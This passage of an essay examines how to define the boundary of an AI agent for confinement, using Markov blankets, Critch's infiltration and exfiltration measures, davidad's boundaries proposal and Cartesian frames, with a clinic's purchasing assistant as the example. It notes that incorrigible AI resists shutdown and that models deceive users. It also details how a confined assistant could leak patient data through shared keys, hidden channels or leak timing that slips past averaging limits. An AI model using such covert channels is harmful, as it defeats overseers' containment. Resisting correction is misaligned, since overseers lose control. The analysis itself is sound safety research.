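The dependence in the chain is also very small. The inside carries about 0.024 bits of information about the outside if we don't know $b$, and about 0.001 bits if we do. In 2025 the philosopher Luca Possati proposed treating blankets as a matter of degree. His "Markov blanket density" varies by location, from 0 where the inside and the outside are fully coupled to 1 where they are fully separated. A simple measure based on the same idea is the share of the mutual information that disappears once we know the blanket, which is about 0.95 for the chain. With a measure like this, we don't have to say that a cell has no boundary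 because of a tiny leftover covariance. But someone still has to choose the variables to measure, and a designer who wants a definite line has to choose how much separation is enough.

### Agents that move

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, have also argued about blankets. In an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski wrote that blankets can't mark an agent's boundary if the agent moves in response to what happens around it. Demski was mainly objecting to Critch, who also uses blankets to describe boundaries.

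The argument starts from a network that describes the physical world, with variables for what is at each place at each time. A blanket is a fixed set of these variables. If an agent stays still or moves along a predictable path, we can pick out the variables that surround it at each moment. But suppose it turns left when it hears a noise and right otherwise. The places on the left will sometimes contain the agent and sometimes empty air, so no fixed set of variables encloses all of the agent and nothing else. Waiting to see which way it goes doesn't help, because independence depends on the probabilities before we learn the values of the variables. Once we know every value, any set of variables counts as a blanket, because there is nothing left to learn.

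We could instead build a network with a variable for the agent's state, wherever the agent is. But Demski argued that we would have to identify the agent first to build this network, so we wouldn't need a blanket to find it.

Another researcher, John Wentworth, replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow. A blanket can be any quantity that makes two groups of variables independent once we know it, even one that we calculate from the original network's variables in a complicated way. An animal's blanket might include the temperature of its skin and the light falling on it, wherever the skin is. Demski accepted this and added a note saying that his argument had unnecessarily assumed that blankets must relate neatly to a causal model.

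Wentworth then partly defended the original argument. He said that if we know which quantity is the blanket, we presumably already know where the agent is, so the simple picture is missing something. Demski disagreed, because we can know that skin temperature and light form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Both are partly right, since we can define an animal's skin temperature without knowing its location, but not without knowing what counts as its skin. Demski also saw a problem with Wentworth's proposal. If a blanket can be any calculated quantity, it may no longer have a clear place in the causal order, and we may not be able to say which parts of it are the agent's inputs and which are its outputs. A confinement rule needs that information. One suggestion in the discussion was to build a simpler causal model on top of the detailed one, so that changing something in either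 has matching effects in the other. That might restore the distinction between inputs and outputs, but the theory still has to be developed.

Cells raise the same difficulty even when they stay in place. Kathryn Nave notes that the slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its entire outer membrane about every 4 to 10 minutes, so a blanket made of particular molecules would disappear long before the organism died. We could instead define the blanket by the membrane's role, but Nave objects that we must then identify that role amid the changing material before we can apply the mathematics. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm for moving blankets is an attempt to do this automatically, but someone still has to supply the observations.

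The clinic's assistant could be a moving agent in this sense. Suppose the supplier runs it on whichever of two servers is less busy. If the variables describe the contents of each server's memory, neither server's variables are the assistant. A blanket around both servers would enclose all of it and a good deal of other software. That fails Eisenstat's requirement that the blanket contain only the agent, but it may be acceptable for confinement, since enclosing too much is usually safer than enclosing too little. It would be a bad choice for limiting processor time, because other programs' work would count towards the assistant's limit. The supplier could instead define the variable as "text entering the assistant's context, wherever it is running". This is easy because software tracks which server has which job, but it depends on somebody having already decided which job is the assistant.

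### What is left of a line around the assistant

In one respect, software is a better case for Markov blankets than a cell is, because the supplier can read the assistant's code and permissions, while biologists have to infer what influences what. This weakens the complaint that finding a blanket takes too much prior knowledge, since the supplier already has much of it. But the code is only a model of the running system. It describes which program may open the notes file, but leaves out the heat the server gives off and, usually, how long each request takes. Variables that are independent in a network built from the code may therefore still depend on each other in the running system, through something the code omits.

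The blanket is still useful for testing a proposed boundary. Suppose the designer puts the language model and the notes file inside, and records everything that passes through the permitted channels. Given that record, nothing in the notes should help to predict what the buyer does. If something does, there may be a hidden channel, or the record may not go back far enough. The file and the buyer may also share a source that the designer forgot, such as a clinic policy that the supplier copied into the notes at installation and that the buyer has on paper. The designer can't tell which explanation is right from the statistical dependence alone, but can test them by changing the notes and seeing whether the buyer's behaviour changes too.

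A finding that the notes don't help to predict anything covers only the variables that the designer measured. A test that records only orders could miss a patient's name that appeared on the screen, because knowing the name wouldn't change which refrigerator the buyer ordered. The designer would also need to measure what the buyer knows.

On this view, whoever writes a confinement rule has to state which model it relies on. "Patients' details must not leave the assistant" would become something like "given the full record of messages and search queries, the patients' names in the notes file must be independent of everything that the buyer and the listed websites receive". This version is narrower, but somebody could check it. Somebody would also have to keep the model up to date, because if the supplier adds a feature that emails a weekly summary to the manager, the old network will have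 no variable for the email, and its blanket will look as complete as before.

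## The view that a boundary is a limit on information flow

Critch's definition allows for leaks from the start. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, a boundary is an approximate separation, and Critch measures in bits how far it fails. He divides the whole world at each moment into four parts:

- the viscera $V$, which are the system's interior
- the active boundary $A$, made up of the features at the edge that the interior mainly controls
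- the passive boundary $P$, made up of the features at the edge that the outside mainly controls
- the environment $E$, which is everything else

For the clinic's assistant, $V$ could be the model and its notes file, $A$ the messages and search queries it sends, $P$ the requests and web pages that reach it, and $E$ the buyer, the websites and the rest of the world. The parts are features of the world and needn't be regions of space, so an agent that moves poses no problem in principle.

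Time passes in steps. Information from the environment should enter only through the passive boundary, and information from the interior should leave only through the active one. Critch calls the failures infiltration and exfiltration. With $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ for the conditional mutual information of $X$ and $Y$ given $Z$, they are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Infil} &= \operatorname{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big) \\
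\text{Exfil} &= \operatorname{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; I\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line defines exfiltration. If we already know everything at the edge and outside, exfiltration is how much better we could predict what happens there next by also knowing the interior. "Agg" stands for a way of combining the steps, such as their average or maximum. In the earlier example where the buyer could see the notes file, the extra 0.06 bits per message were exfiltration. If somebody at the supplier edited the notes directly, that would be infiltration.

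The two formulas cover the same four influences that are missing from Friston's equations of motion, but they also measure how close those influences are to being absent. Like the blanket condition, the formulas are symmetric, so swapping the two sides of the boundary only changes which leak we call infiltration.

Critch's condition for a perfect information boundary, that both quantities are zero, isn't quite sufficient. Suppose a common source sends the same new random bit inside and outside at every step. Because the next bit is always new, neither side's current state helps to predict the other's next state, so both quantities are zero. But the two sides share a secret key, which the assistant could use to hide information in its permitted messages. Shorter steps would expose the source, since the bit has to leave the source before it arrives inside.

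Steps that are too long cause the opposite error. If the assistant writes a message and the buyer reads it within a single step, the formula counts permitted output as exfiltration. Critch leaves the length of a step to future work and doesn't think it crucial. That may be right for a general theory of living things, but a designer would have to choose a step length before measuring anything.

### Systems that keep their own boundaries going

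These measures make precise the first three of Critch's four conditions for a living system: it is part of the world, it has a boundary that approximately separates its interior from the rest, and the boundary has active and passive parts. The fourth, which is deliberately circular, is that the boundary and interior together carry out a decision-making process that perpetuates all four conditions. For example, a cell that stops repairing its membrane soon loses the ability to repair it.

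Critch makes this precise with a decision rule, which takes the current $V$, $A$ and $P$ and gives probabilities for the next $V$ and $A$. The rule ignores the environment, so its probabilities will be somewhat wrong whenever there is infiltration. One measure of error Critch suggests is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise from predicting with the wrong probabilities. On that measure, the infiltration at a step is exactly the smallest error any such rule can have.

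A rule fits the system over a period if the rule's errors stay small throughout. This requires the boundary to stay fairly intact and the system not to do things that stop the rule from describing it. The system's decisions don't have to be good, because the error measures only how well the rule predicts them.

It is doubtful whether the clinic's assistant meets the fourth condition. The supplier restarts it after a crash and decides which programs may open its notes file, and the assistant does nothing to maintain either arrangement. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) distinguishes living systems from machines on the grounds that living systems continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries.

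Needing help doesn't in itself disqualify a system. Critch says that an organism also needs a sufficiently hospitable environment, and people depend on farmers. The formal version of the condition is more lenient, because a rule can keep fitting a system that merely doesn't wreck itself. A sealed vacuum flask would come close to passing. So the assistant probably fails the condition as Critch words it but passes the formal version.

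Updates complicate this. When the supplier replaces the model's weights, a large amount of information enters the interior, and the old decision rule may no longer fit. In an example from Critch, two single-celled paramecia open their boundaries to exchange DNA. Each does so by following its own decision rule, so the DNA crosses their boundaries without violating them. Similarly, an update might not violate an assistant's boundary if the assistant's decision rule includes accepting signed updates from its supplier.

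An AI system that met the fourth condition, by working hard to perpetuate its current boundary, might resist being shut down. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, describes an incorrigible AI, one that its makers can't effectively correct, as one that defends the boundary around its own processing too well. A corrigible AI lets people in to stop it or rewrite its code. For confinement, it therefore seems better to drop the fourth condition and have people maintain the boundary, as they do with a box.

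### Counting bits

Critch advises designers to define containment boundaries by information flow rather than by preferences. He is responding to the suggestion that an aligned AI wouldn't need a box because it would stay where we prefer it to be. He argues that we can observe preferences only indirectly, through behaviour, whereas different observers can often agree on a boundary by counting bits of mutual information.

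Another reason to follow the advice, I think, is that a box matters most when the AI's preferences have turned out wrong, so the box's definition shouldn't depend on them.

But observers will get the same count only if they start from the same probabilities. Suppose a password is the same in every history we consider. Our probabilities then include no uncertainty about it, so a program that shows it to a stranger counts as leaking zero bits. A program that leaks only when it receives a certain phrase also scores zero if we give that phrase zero probability. The probabilities have to represent what outsiders don't know and what they might try.

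The way we combine the steps matters just as much. Suppose the interior holds a fresh random bit at each step. With probability 0.1 the bit reaches the outside directly, bypassing the active boundary, and otherwise the outside receives a fair coin flip in its place. The two bits then match with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, and the exfiltration per step is

$$
1 + 0.55\log_2 0.55 + 0.45\log_2 0.45 \approx 0.0072 \text{ bits}
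$$

If each real bit were marked to distinguish it from the coin flips, the leak would be 0.1 bits per step, about 14 times as much as without the marks.

A leak of 0.0072 bits per step comes to about 7,200 bits a second at a million steps a second. If the interior could choose its bits and use a good error-correcting code, it could send a page of text roughly every three seconds. The table compares this system with a slower one and with one that leaks rarely.

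| System | Average per step | Largest in one step | Total in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady leak, a million steps a second | 0.0072 bits | 0.0072 bits | 624 million bits |
| Same leak, one step a second | 0.0072 bits | 0.0072 bits | 624 bits |
| One leak of 1,000 bits a day, a million steps a second | 0.00000001 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

A designer who allows an average of 0.01 bits per step would approve all three systems. One who allows at most 0.01 bits in any step would reject only the third, and one who allows 800 bits a day would approve only the second. Critch also mentions a discounted average, which gives later steps less weight. If the weight fell by a millionth per step, a fast system could wait a minute and then leak with almost no limit.

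For secrets, the total is usually the right choice, because a patient's record doesn't become private again while the system leaks nothing. The designer then has to specify the period, since the total of a steady leak grows without limit. The formula mostly avoids counting the same secret twice when the steps are added up, because it conditions on the current environment. If the environment remembers what it has already received, only new information counts.

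Critch's claim that observers can measure boundaries holds up fairly well here. An auditor who knew which interior bit to compare with which outside bit could expect the matches to exceed half by three standard errors after about 900 steps, enough to reveal the leak. The fast system runs that many steps in less than a millisecond. But checking a million interior bits by the same standard would produce more than 1,300 false alarms, and a leak that depended on combinations of bits would be even harder to find.

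### Harm through the permitted channel

Even if both leaks are zero, the assistant can tell the buyer to set the refrigerator to 15°C, which will spoil the vaccines. The exfiltration formula takes the active boundary as known, so nothing the assistant puts in its messages counts as a leak, not even a patient's name in a recommendation. The name would count under noninterference, a stricter requirement from computer security that forbids secrets from affecting what an outsider sees through any channel.

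A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* makes a similar objection about the person on the receiving end. Knowing that nobody can hijack you through a side channel doesn't help much if they can still do it through the inputs you accept. The commenter's low-level practical remedy is to accept no input, possibly for a very long time. The clinic can't do that because it wants the assistant's advice.

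The number of bits also doesn't measure harm. Picking out one patient among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, as does reporting a three-digit reading from the server's thermometer. A single bit could decide whether the clinic throws away its stock of vaccines.

A defender could reply that low exfiltration is worth having because it makes inspection possible. If nearly everything that leaves the interior goes through the messages, someone who reads them has a chance of catching what matters. The designer can also narrow the permitted channel. If the screen can show only one of eight refrigerators, each recommendation carries at most 3 bits, which is too little for the assistant to argue with the buyer. Even so, 100 recommendations could carry 300 bits, enough to identify 30 patients to somebody who knew the code. A narrow channel also makes the assistant less useful, because it can no longer explain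 its recommendations to the buyer.

Critch also proposes scoped consequentialism, in which an agent has a goal and a scope, and looks for effective ways to reach the goal while reasoning and acting only within the scope. His model is the scope of work in an ordinary job. An electrician may change things in your home through repairs you have agreed to, but may not sneak in to unplug a heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault. Rigging your thermostat to send emails from your account would also be out of scope, although the thermostat is electrical, because the emails don't contribute to the repair.

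The scope restricts how the work is done as well as its result, and sometimes what the worker should think about. Critch believes it would be a mistake to combine the scope and the goal into a single objective. One danger is that an agent that traded them off would leave its scope whenever the gain was large enough.

Critch treats the electrician's scope as a boundary. Once the electrician is inside, the repairs are supposed to separate the electrician from the other parts of your life. For the assistant, the recommendation and the reasons for it could play that role. Once we know which refrigerator it recommended and its reasons about price and temperature, nothing else inside the assistant should help us predict what happens in the rest of the clinic. This condition limits information flow, which we could in principle measure in bits. It would rule out a hidden patient name or a message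 that worked on the buyer's fear of the manager.

It wouldn't rule out the advice to use 15°C, because the assistant is supposed to advise on refrigerator temperatures. The clinic would still need someone who knows about vaccines. Someone also has to write the scope, and the part that covers the assistant's reasoning is hard to check from outside.

### Boundaries around people

The boundary discussed so far surrounds the AI system and is meant to limit what gets out. A related proposal is that an AI system should respect the boundaries around people. Meeting one requirement doesn't guarantee meeting the other, since an assistant might be perfectly confined and still manipulate its one user, or be unconfined and leave everybody alone.

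The proposal is associated with David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who until 2026 directed the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research funding agency. It rests on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which is that possible futures have certain features people can understand, and that keeping all of these near zero would make an existential catastrophe unlikely. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, davidad hoped that violations of people's boundaries would be such features. He considered this goal far less ambitious than giving an AI human values. It would cover deaths from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, because cancer develops inside a person's Markov blanket.

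Davidad's plan used both kinds of boundary. In 2023 he proposed keeping superintelligent capabilities in a box and extracting only plans for bounded tasks over limited periods. People would accept a plan only if they could verify that it met safety criteria, including not violating humans' natural boundaries. The 2024 post *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* describes the aim as locating the important boundaries in the world and somehow protecting them. These boundaries are mainly around humans, and to some degree around animals, plants and perhaps institutions.

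*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. A virus that gets past the skin's defences would count. But a lie reaches a person through their eyes and ears, which belong to the passive boundary, so on a strict reading it isn't infiltration. The definition of confinement has the same gap.

A commenter on the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* gives two other kinds of counterexample. A surgeon crosses a patient's boundary without doing anything wrong. Conversely, everyone could die without anyone's boundary being crossed if AI systems took over the whole economy, waited until people could no longer run it, and then stopped maintaining it.

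The compilation's author replies that the patient consented, and that the AI systems would have broken an agreement to support people, which is a kind of theft. Both answers are sensible, but they depend on consent and promises, which the formulas don't contain. Counting the bits that cross a patient's skin doesn't show whether the patient agreed to the operation. A theory of boundaries that includes consent may still be simpler than a full theory of human values, but it loses some of the objectivity that made boundaries attractive.

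The research programme has since moved towards cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than he expected, and named a formally verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reports that he then handed the programme over to Nora Ammann and became a technical adviser.

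ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a plan, revised in May 2026, to build tools that fleets of AI agents can use to produce mathematically verified software. It lists eight new cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. The projects' aims include containing AI agents, but the document doesn't mention boundaries around people. ARIA also says that events have disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. That undercuts davidad's earlier plan, because a box protects people only from the systems that someone keeps in it.

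Davidad's own views have changed too. In *Dialogue*, a debate with Gabriel Alfour, he argues that frontier models have grasped a natural concept of goodness, which makes alignment much easier than he had thought. Alfour objects that the models still regularly lie to him, and davidad agrees that they often try to deceive their users. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, another conversation from early 2026, davidad and Vals discuss whether individuals are cleanly separate at all. Davidad says that treating individuals as non-overlapping is an important approximation for many purposes, but that value and meaning come from the overlap between systems. This view is compatible with protecting people's boundaries, but it makes boundaries a less likely foundation for a whole account of safety.

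## The view that the boundary is a choice of description

Critch thinks observers can agree on a boundary by counting bits, but they would first have to agree on the variables, the probabilities and the length of a step. Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement about agency depends on prior choices of this kind, which they call a reference frame. On their view, agency is relative in a similar way to speed. A seated passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the track, and neither figure is the real one.

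### Four commitments

They start from a definition that they take largely from Barandiaran and colleagues. To have agency, a system must:

- have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings
- be the source of its own actions
- have goals or norms
- adapt its behaviour in pursuit of them

The boundary comes first because we can't ask whether something has goals until we have said what that thing is. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, who can use it to act or to observe. Someone knocking apples off a tree acts through the stick, for instance, while someone prodding the bed of a stream feels through it. Anna Harutyunyan, one of Abel's co-authors, used the example in a 2020 essay, *What is an agent?*, to point out that the boundary could plausibly include the stick or leave it out. Abel and colleagues also cite Clark and Chalmers in support, which is a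 little odd because Clark and Chalmers thought there was a right answer and that Otto's notebook belonged inside the boundary.

The other three properties need commitments too. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its own movement, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball doesn't. But to say where an action comes from, we have to choose which causes to represent, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own causal test for agents. We can also invent a goal for anything. We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C wants the room to be at 20°C. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. We therefore need a further principle, such as Daniel Dennett's suggestion that we attribute goals to a system when doing so is useful. Whether a system adapts depends on what we count as a change. A program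 that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if we count any response to new input, but not if we count only changes to the rule it follows.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical. They haven't yet defined a frame mathematically, and they say it is unclear which principles for choosing one are defensible. They also call the choices arbitrary, which is stronger than the argument supports. The argument shows that we need some commitment before we can judge whether a system is an agent, but we can have good reasons for that commitment, as a ticket inspector does for measuring a passenger's speed relative to the train. The zero reward shows only that watching a system's behaviour doesn't reveal its goal. An engineer who can read the training code, or change the system's situation and see what it does, has more evidence about that goal.

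Someone might also object that a different boundary defines a different system, so the answers should change. Abel and colleagues reply that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone. That is fair for agency in general, but a confinement rule depends mainly on the boundary, and whoever writes the rule still has to say which system it applies to.

### One learning problem, two guarantees

Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* shows how much can depend on this choice with a small example. A learning program faces two equally likely situations, A and B. It has only one action, which earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. Before the program sees anything, a preprocessing step merges the two situations, much as shrinking an image can make two screens look identical. The program can therefore predict only the average reward, 0.5.

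A standard result guarantees that the program's average reward $v$ will satisfy

$$v \ge v^* - 2\sqrt{C\,(\varepsilon + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

Here $v^*$ is the best achievable average reward, which is 0.5. The constant $C$ depends on how well the data cover the available actions, and is 1 because there is only one action. The term $\varepsilon$ is the error from limited data, which we can set to zero. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the average squared gap between the true expected rewards and the program's closest available prediction.

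If we count the merging as part of the environment, the environment presents a single situation, in which the reward is 1 or 0 at random. The prediction of 0.5 is exactly right, so $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is zero and the guarantee is 0.5. If we instead count the merging as part of the agent, the environment presents two situations, with expected rewards of 1 and 0, and the prediction is wrong by 0.5 in each. The average squared gap is then 0.25, so the guarantee is $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$.

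Either way, the program does the same calculations on the same data and earns 0.5 on average. Both guarantees are true, but the second is useless because no reward is ever below zero. Jiang acknowledges that a program with only one action can't choose badly, but the example is meant to show that the standard theory treats two descriptions of one problem differently.

If we fix what a program does, its average reward is the same wherever we draw the line between agent and environment, because we can measure it by running the program. But the best achievable reward depends on where we draw the line. In an extreme description, which Jiang calls "boundary 0", we put the outcomes of all future random events into the environment's starting state. Everything that follows is then deterministic, and the ideal agent knows every coin toss in advance, so almost any real program would look bad by comparison.

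### Guarantees that don't depend on the line

Jiang's remedy is to refer to situations only through the predictions the program can make, averaged over data that its own behaviour could produce. The new analysis requires some available prediction to be right on average for each such set of data, whereas the standard analysis requires it to be right in every situation.

The program must also be able to find this prediction by minimising squared error, which doesn't follow automatically. Suppose the action really earns 0.5 in both situations, and the program can predict either "1 in A and 0 in B" or "0.6 in both". The first prediction has the right average, but its squared error is 0.25 and that of the second is only 0.01, so the program picks the second. Jiang therefore adds the condition that any other prediction's extra squared error must equal its average squared distance from the valid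 one. When both conditions hold, the guarantee becomes

$$v \ge v^{f^*} - 2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$$

where $v^{f^*}$ is the average reward from acting on the valid prediction. In the example, this gives 0.5 under both descriptions.

These conditions are also easier to check. To confirm that a prediction is right in each situation, we would have to see the same situation repeatedly, which may never happen in ordinary data. We can estimate averages by sampling, though checking every case that the conditions cover would take a lot of work. However, the analysis sets a lower standard, since it compares the program with the best that its own predictions allow, not with the best conceivable agent. Jiang doesn't recommend giving up the older kind of analysis, because its stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier.

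A safety guarantee could take the same form only if its conclusion and its assumptions meant the same thing wherever we drew the line around the clinic's assistant. The conclusion "the assistant never discloses a patient's name" doesn't meet this condition, because writing a name in the notes file is a disclosure on some boundaries and not on others. "No patient's name appears on a public website" and "the clinic's account never pays out more than £5,000 a month" both meet it, since neither mentions the assistant. An assumption that the assistant behaved well in testing, for example, doesn't meet it, because its meaning depends on which parts the testers counted as the assistant.

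Guarantees of this sort don't identify who is responsible. If payments reach the £5,000 limit, the clinic still has to find out whether the assistant's advice or the manager's own shopping used up the money. Jiang's method carries over only in part, because it deals with averages over ordinary data, whereas a safety guarantee usually has to cover rare events, including ones that somebody causes on purpose.

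### A table of options

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, noted that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment. Garrabrant later developed a theory that compares different ways of separating them. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of possible states of the environment, and a rule that gives an outcome $a \cdot e$ for each option $a$ and state $e$. Unlike a frame in Abel and colleagues' sense, this one leaves out goals, but it comes with exact rules for getting from one frame to another.

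We can write a small frame as a table. Here the agent is the clinic's language model and the environment is the buyer:

| | Buyer follows the advice | Buyer orders nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends the small refrigerator | Small one ordered | No order |
| Model recommends the large refrigerator | Large one ordered | No order |

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first post in Garrabrant's original series, defines what an agent can do in terms of such tables. An agent can ensure something if one of its rows guarantees it, and can prevent something if one of its rows rules it out. It controls whatever it can both ensure and prevent. The model can prevent an order for the large refrigerator by recommending the small one. But it can't ensure that the clinic buys either refrigerator, because the buyer may order nothing, and the model controls nothing in this table.

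Four operations change the frame:

- Internalizing moves a choice into the agent. If we add the buyer's choice to the model's, the combined agent has four options and the environment has only one state. Two of the options lead to no order, and the theory treats options with identical results as the same. That leaves three options, and the combined agent controls all three outcomes.
- Externalizing moves a choice out. If we now move the model's recommendation into the environment, the buyer is the agent. The buyer controls whether there is an order but not which refrigerator it is for.
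- Committing removes rows. If the supplier allows the model to recommend only the small refrigerator, the second row disappears.
- Assuming removes columns. If we assume that the buyer always follows the advice, the second column disappears, and the model controls which refrigerator the clinic gets.

How powerful the model looks therefore depends on what we assume about the buyer. An engineer will conclude that the model controls the purchase if they expect the buyer to obey it, and that it controls nothing if they allow for a sceptical buyer.

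Internalizing and externalizing rearrange the table but keep the same outcomes in it, so a guarantee that an outcome is absent doesn't depend on where the line is drawn. If an outcome appears nowhere in the model's table, it appears nowhere in the table for the model and buyer combined. For example, a refrigerator whose controls stop at 8°C removes "someone sets it to 15°C" from every such table. Assuming that the buyer would refuse to set it that high also removes the outcome, but that guarantee fails if the assumption is wrong.

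The guarantee covers only the outcomes that the table distinguishes. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, someone enjoys apples and oranges equally but prefers chocolate. If the outcomes record only how much the person enjoys the snack, the table doesn't show which fruit they got. The clinic's table similarly records only the order, so a recommendation that includes a patient's name looks the same as one that doesn't. The theory also doesn't include probabilities yet, which Garrabrant and colleagues list as future work. The table would therefore include an outcome that requires the model to guess a twenty-digit password, without marking it as less likely than the others.

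Inputs don't have a separate place in the table. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* illustrates this with a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If the person can check the weather first, they have four options instead of two, because they can also carry it only in rain or only in sun. Being able to observe the rain amounts to having these extra rows. It follows that no agent can both observe and control the same thing, apart from trivial cases. If we move the weather inside the agent, the rain becomes something it chooses. Similarly, the assistant might respond to the buyer's decision when the buyer is outside the boundary, but if the buyer is inside, that decision becomes one of the assistant's own choices and no longer belongs on a list of what crosses the boundary.

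### Subagents without a location

A subagent, in the ordinary sense, is a system that an agent creates or directs and that acts on its behalf. Garrabrant and colleagues give a wider definition that refers only to options. Let $D$ be a frame in which the agent's options are $v$ and the environment's states are $e$. To describe a possible subagent, we make another table, whose rows $b$ are the subagent's own options and whose columns $f$ are whatever else helps to decide what $D$'s agent does. Each entry, $b \star f$, is one of the options $v$. A frame $C$ is a subagent of $D$ if, ignoring duplicate rows and columns, its outcomes are

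$$(b \star f) \cdot e$$

So a subagent is something whose choices help determine which of the larger agent's options occurs. The second copy of the model could run in another country, on another company's hardware, and still be a subagent of the clinic's assistant. The buyer is a subagent of the model and buyer combined, even though nobody created the buyer for that purpose.

The definition also covers an agent that has narrowed its own options. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver who can take the highway, a seaside road or a country road. If she rules out the country road, she becomes a subagent of her earlier self. They prove that every subagent relation breaks down into two steps, in which the larger agent first gives up some options and the smaller one then shares the remaining choice with others. The assistant might commit to a shortlist of three refrigerators, then let the first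 copy choose the maker and the second choose the size. This proof does not settle whether a limit on the assistant's processor time would also apply to the second copy.

Under this definition, if a subagent can ensure an outcome whatever the rest of the agent does, the whole agent can ensure it too. So an engineer who shows that the whole agent can't ensure some outcome has shown the same for every subagent. This is useful for safety, but it is a weak guarantee, because an agent can help cause an outcome that it can't ensure. The model can't ensure that the vaccines spoil, because the buyer might ignore bad advice, but they could still spoil if the buyer follows it.

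### Does anything go?

If every boundary is a choice, a supplier could choose one under which its product never breaks a rule. For example, the supplier could define the agent as only the model's trained weights, which send no messages and spend no money.

One answer is that choosing a description doesn't change what happens. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) treats goals and beliefs as things an observer attributes to a system, and allows that another observer might attribute different ones. How the agent and its environment change over time is still physical and, in principle, testable. A payment stays on the clinic's bank statement even if the supplier redefines the agent.

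Some frames also misdescribe the system. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) warns that many apparent signs of agency come from the model used to describe a system. It measures whether an agent's choices lead to different futures outside it by the most information those choices could convey about those futures. Suppose the buyer follows the model's advice eight times in ten and otherwise orders nothing. The model's choice between two refrigerators can then convey up to 0.8 bits through the purchase. If the supplier allows only one recommendation, the figure is zero, however active the model appears.

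The same paper warns against mistaking events set by an outside schedule for the model's choices. For instance, if the notes file loads automatically each morning, a frame would be wrong to list that loading among the model's actions.

A correct description can still be a bad one to work with. In another of Jiang's examples, a player wins or loses at the end of a game, and playing well raises the chance of winning. We can redescribe the final chance event as a choice between two buttons, where an expert can see which button wins. The expert always wins, so it has no reason to play well beforehand. A learner who can't see which button wins could copy the expert perfectly and learn nothing useful, so the original description is better for training that learner.

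The best frame may also change. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow. For example, if the assistant learns which query brings up a supplier's price list, a designer might start to treat fetching the list as one action rather than as a query followed by an unpredictable reply.

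*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a more philosophical objection. If an outside agent has to define the boundary between a system and its surroundings, another agent has to define that agent's boundary, and so on forever. This would be a serious problem for explaining how the first agents arose. But the facts about what follows from a given frame could hold without anyone choosing it, just as a passenger has a speed relative to the track whether or not anyone measures it. Someone does have to choose the frame for a confinement rule, but in practice the clinic can do that without first settling what makes its manager an agent.

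### A line fixed by contract

People who evaluate AI agents often stipulate where the agent ends and its environment begins. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tests an agent built on the coding system Codex on three sets of tasks, using what the paper calls an interaction contract. Under this contract, the environment describes the task, the agent sends actions in a set format and receives files in return, and the environment controls when the session ends. A small client program carries the messages, and Rodionov counts it as part of the agent. Any change to the environment's side of the contract creates a new version of the environment, so that agents being compared face the same one.

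This makes it possible to say what improved. When Rodionov changed one instruction to encourage Codex to stop and report difficulties, the average score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, rose by 1.37 to 7.29 percentage points in four configurations. In a further test, Rodionov had a short script, instead of Codex, decide whether to restart a lost game. That closed roughly 34 to 60 percent of the remaining gap to an agent designed for those games. Under the contract, the script is part of the agent, so the agent improved. If Rodionov had drawn the boundary around Codex alone, the script would have been part of the environment, and the same scores would mean that Codex does better when its environment is easier.

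The line doesn't follow any obvious physical edge. The agent and the environment run in separate containers, which are isolated compartments for software, but the agent's container has to contact an outside service for its language model, so the largest part of the agent is elsewhere. The environment's side can also read the agent's designated working files, while the agent can't read the environment's. These details don't affect score comparisons as long as the line stays where it is, but they would matter to someone who mistook the container for the agent and tried to confine the agent by sealing it.

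### Two frames for the clinic's assistant

The clinic and its supplier could reasonably describe the assistant in different ways, and all four of Abel and colleagues' commitments might differ:

| Commitment | Supplier's frame | Clinic's frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | One run of the model | The model, the notes file and the second copy |
| Causes represented | Text in and text out | Requests, notes and purchases |
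| Goal | A good answer to the current request | Cold vaccines within the budget |
| What counts as adapting | A change in the trained weights | A change in the advice from week to week |

Suppose a refrigerator arrives late. The model records this in the notes file and stops recommending that maker. In the clinic's frame, the assistant has adapted to experience in pursuit of a goal, as we would expect an agent to do. In the supplier's frame, nothing has adapted because the weights haven't changed, so by the four-part definition the model isn't an agent.

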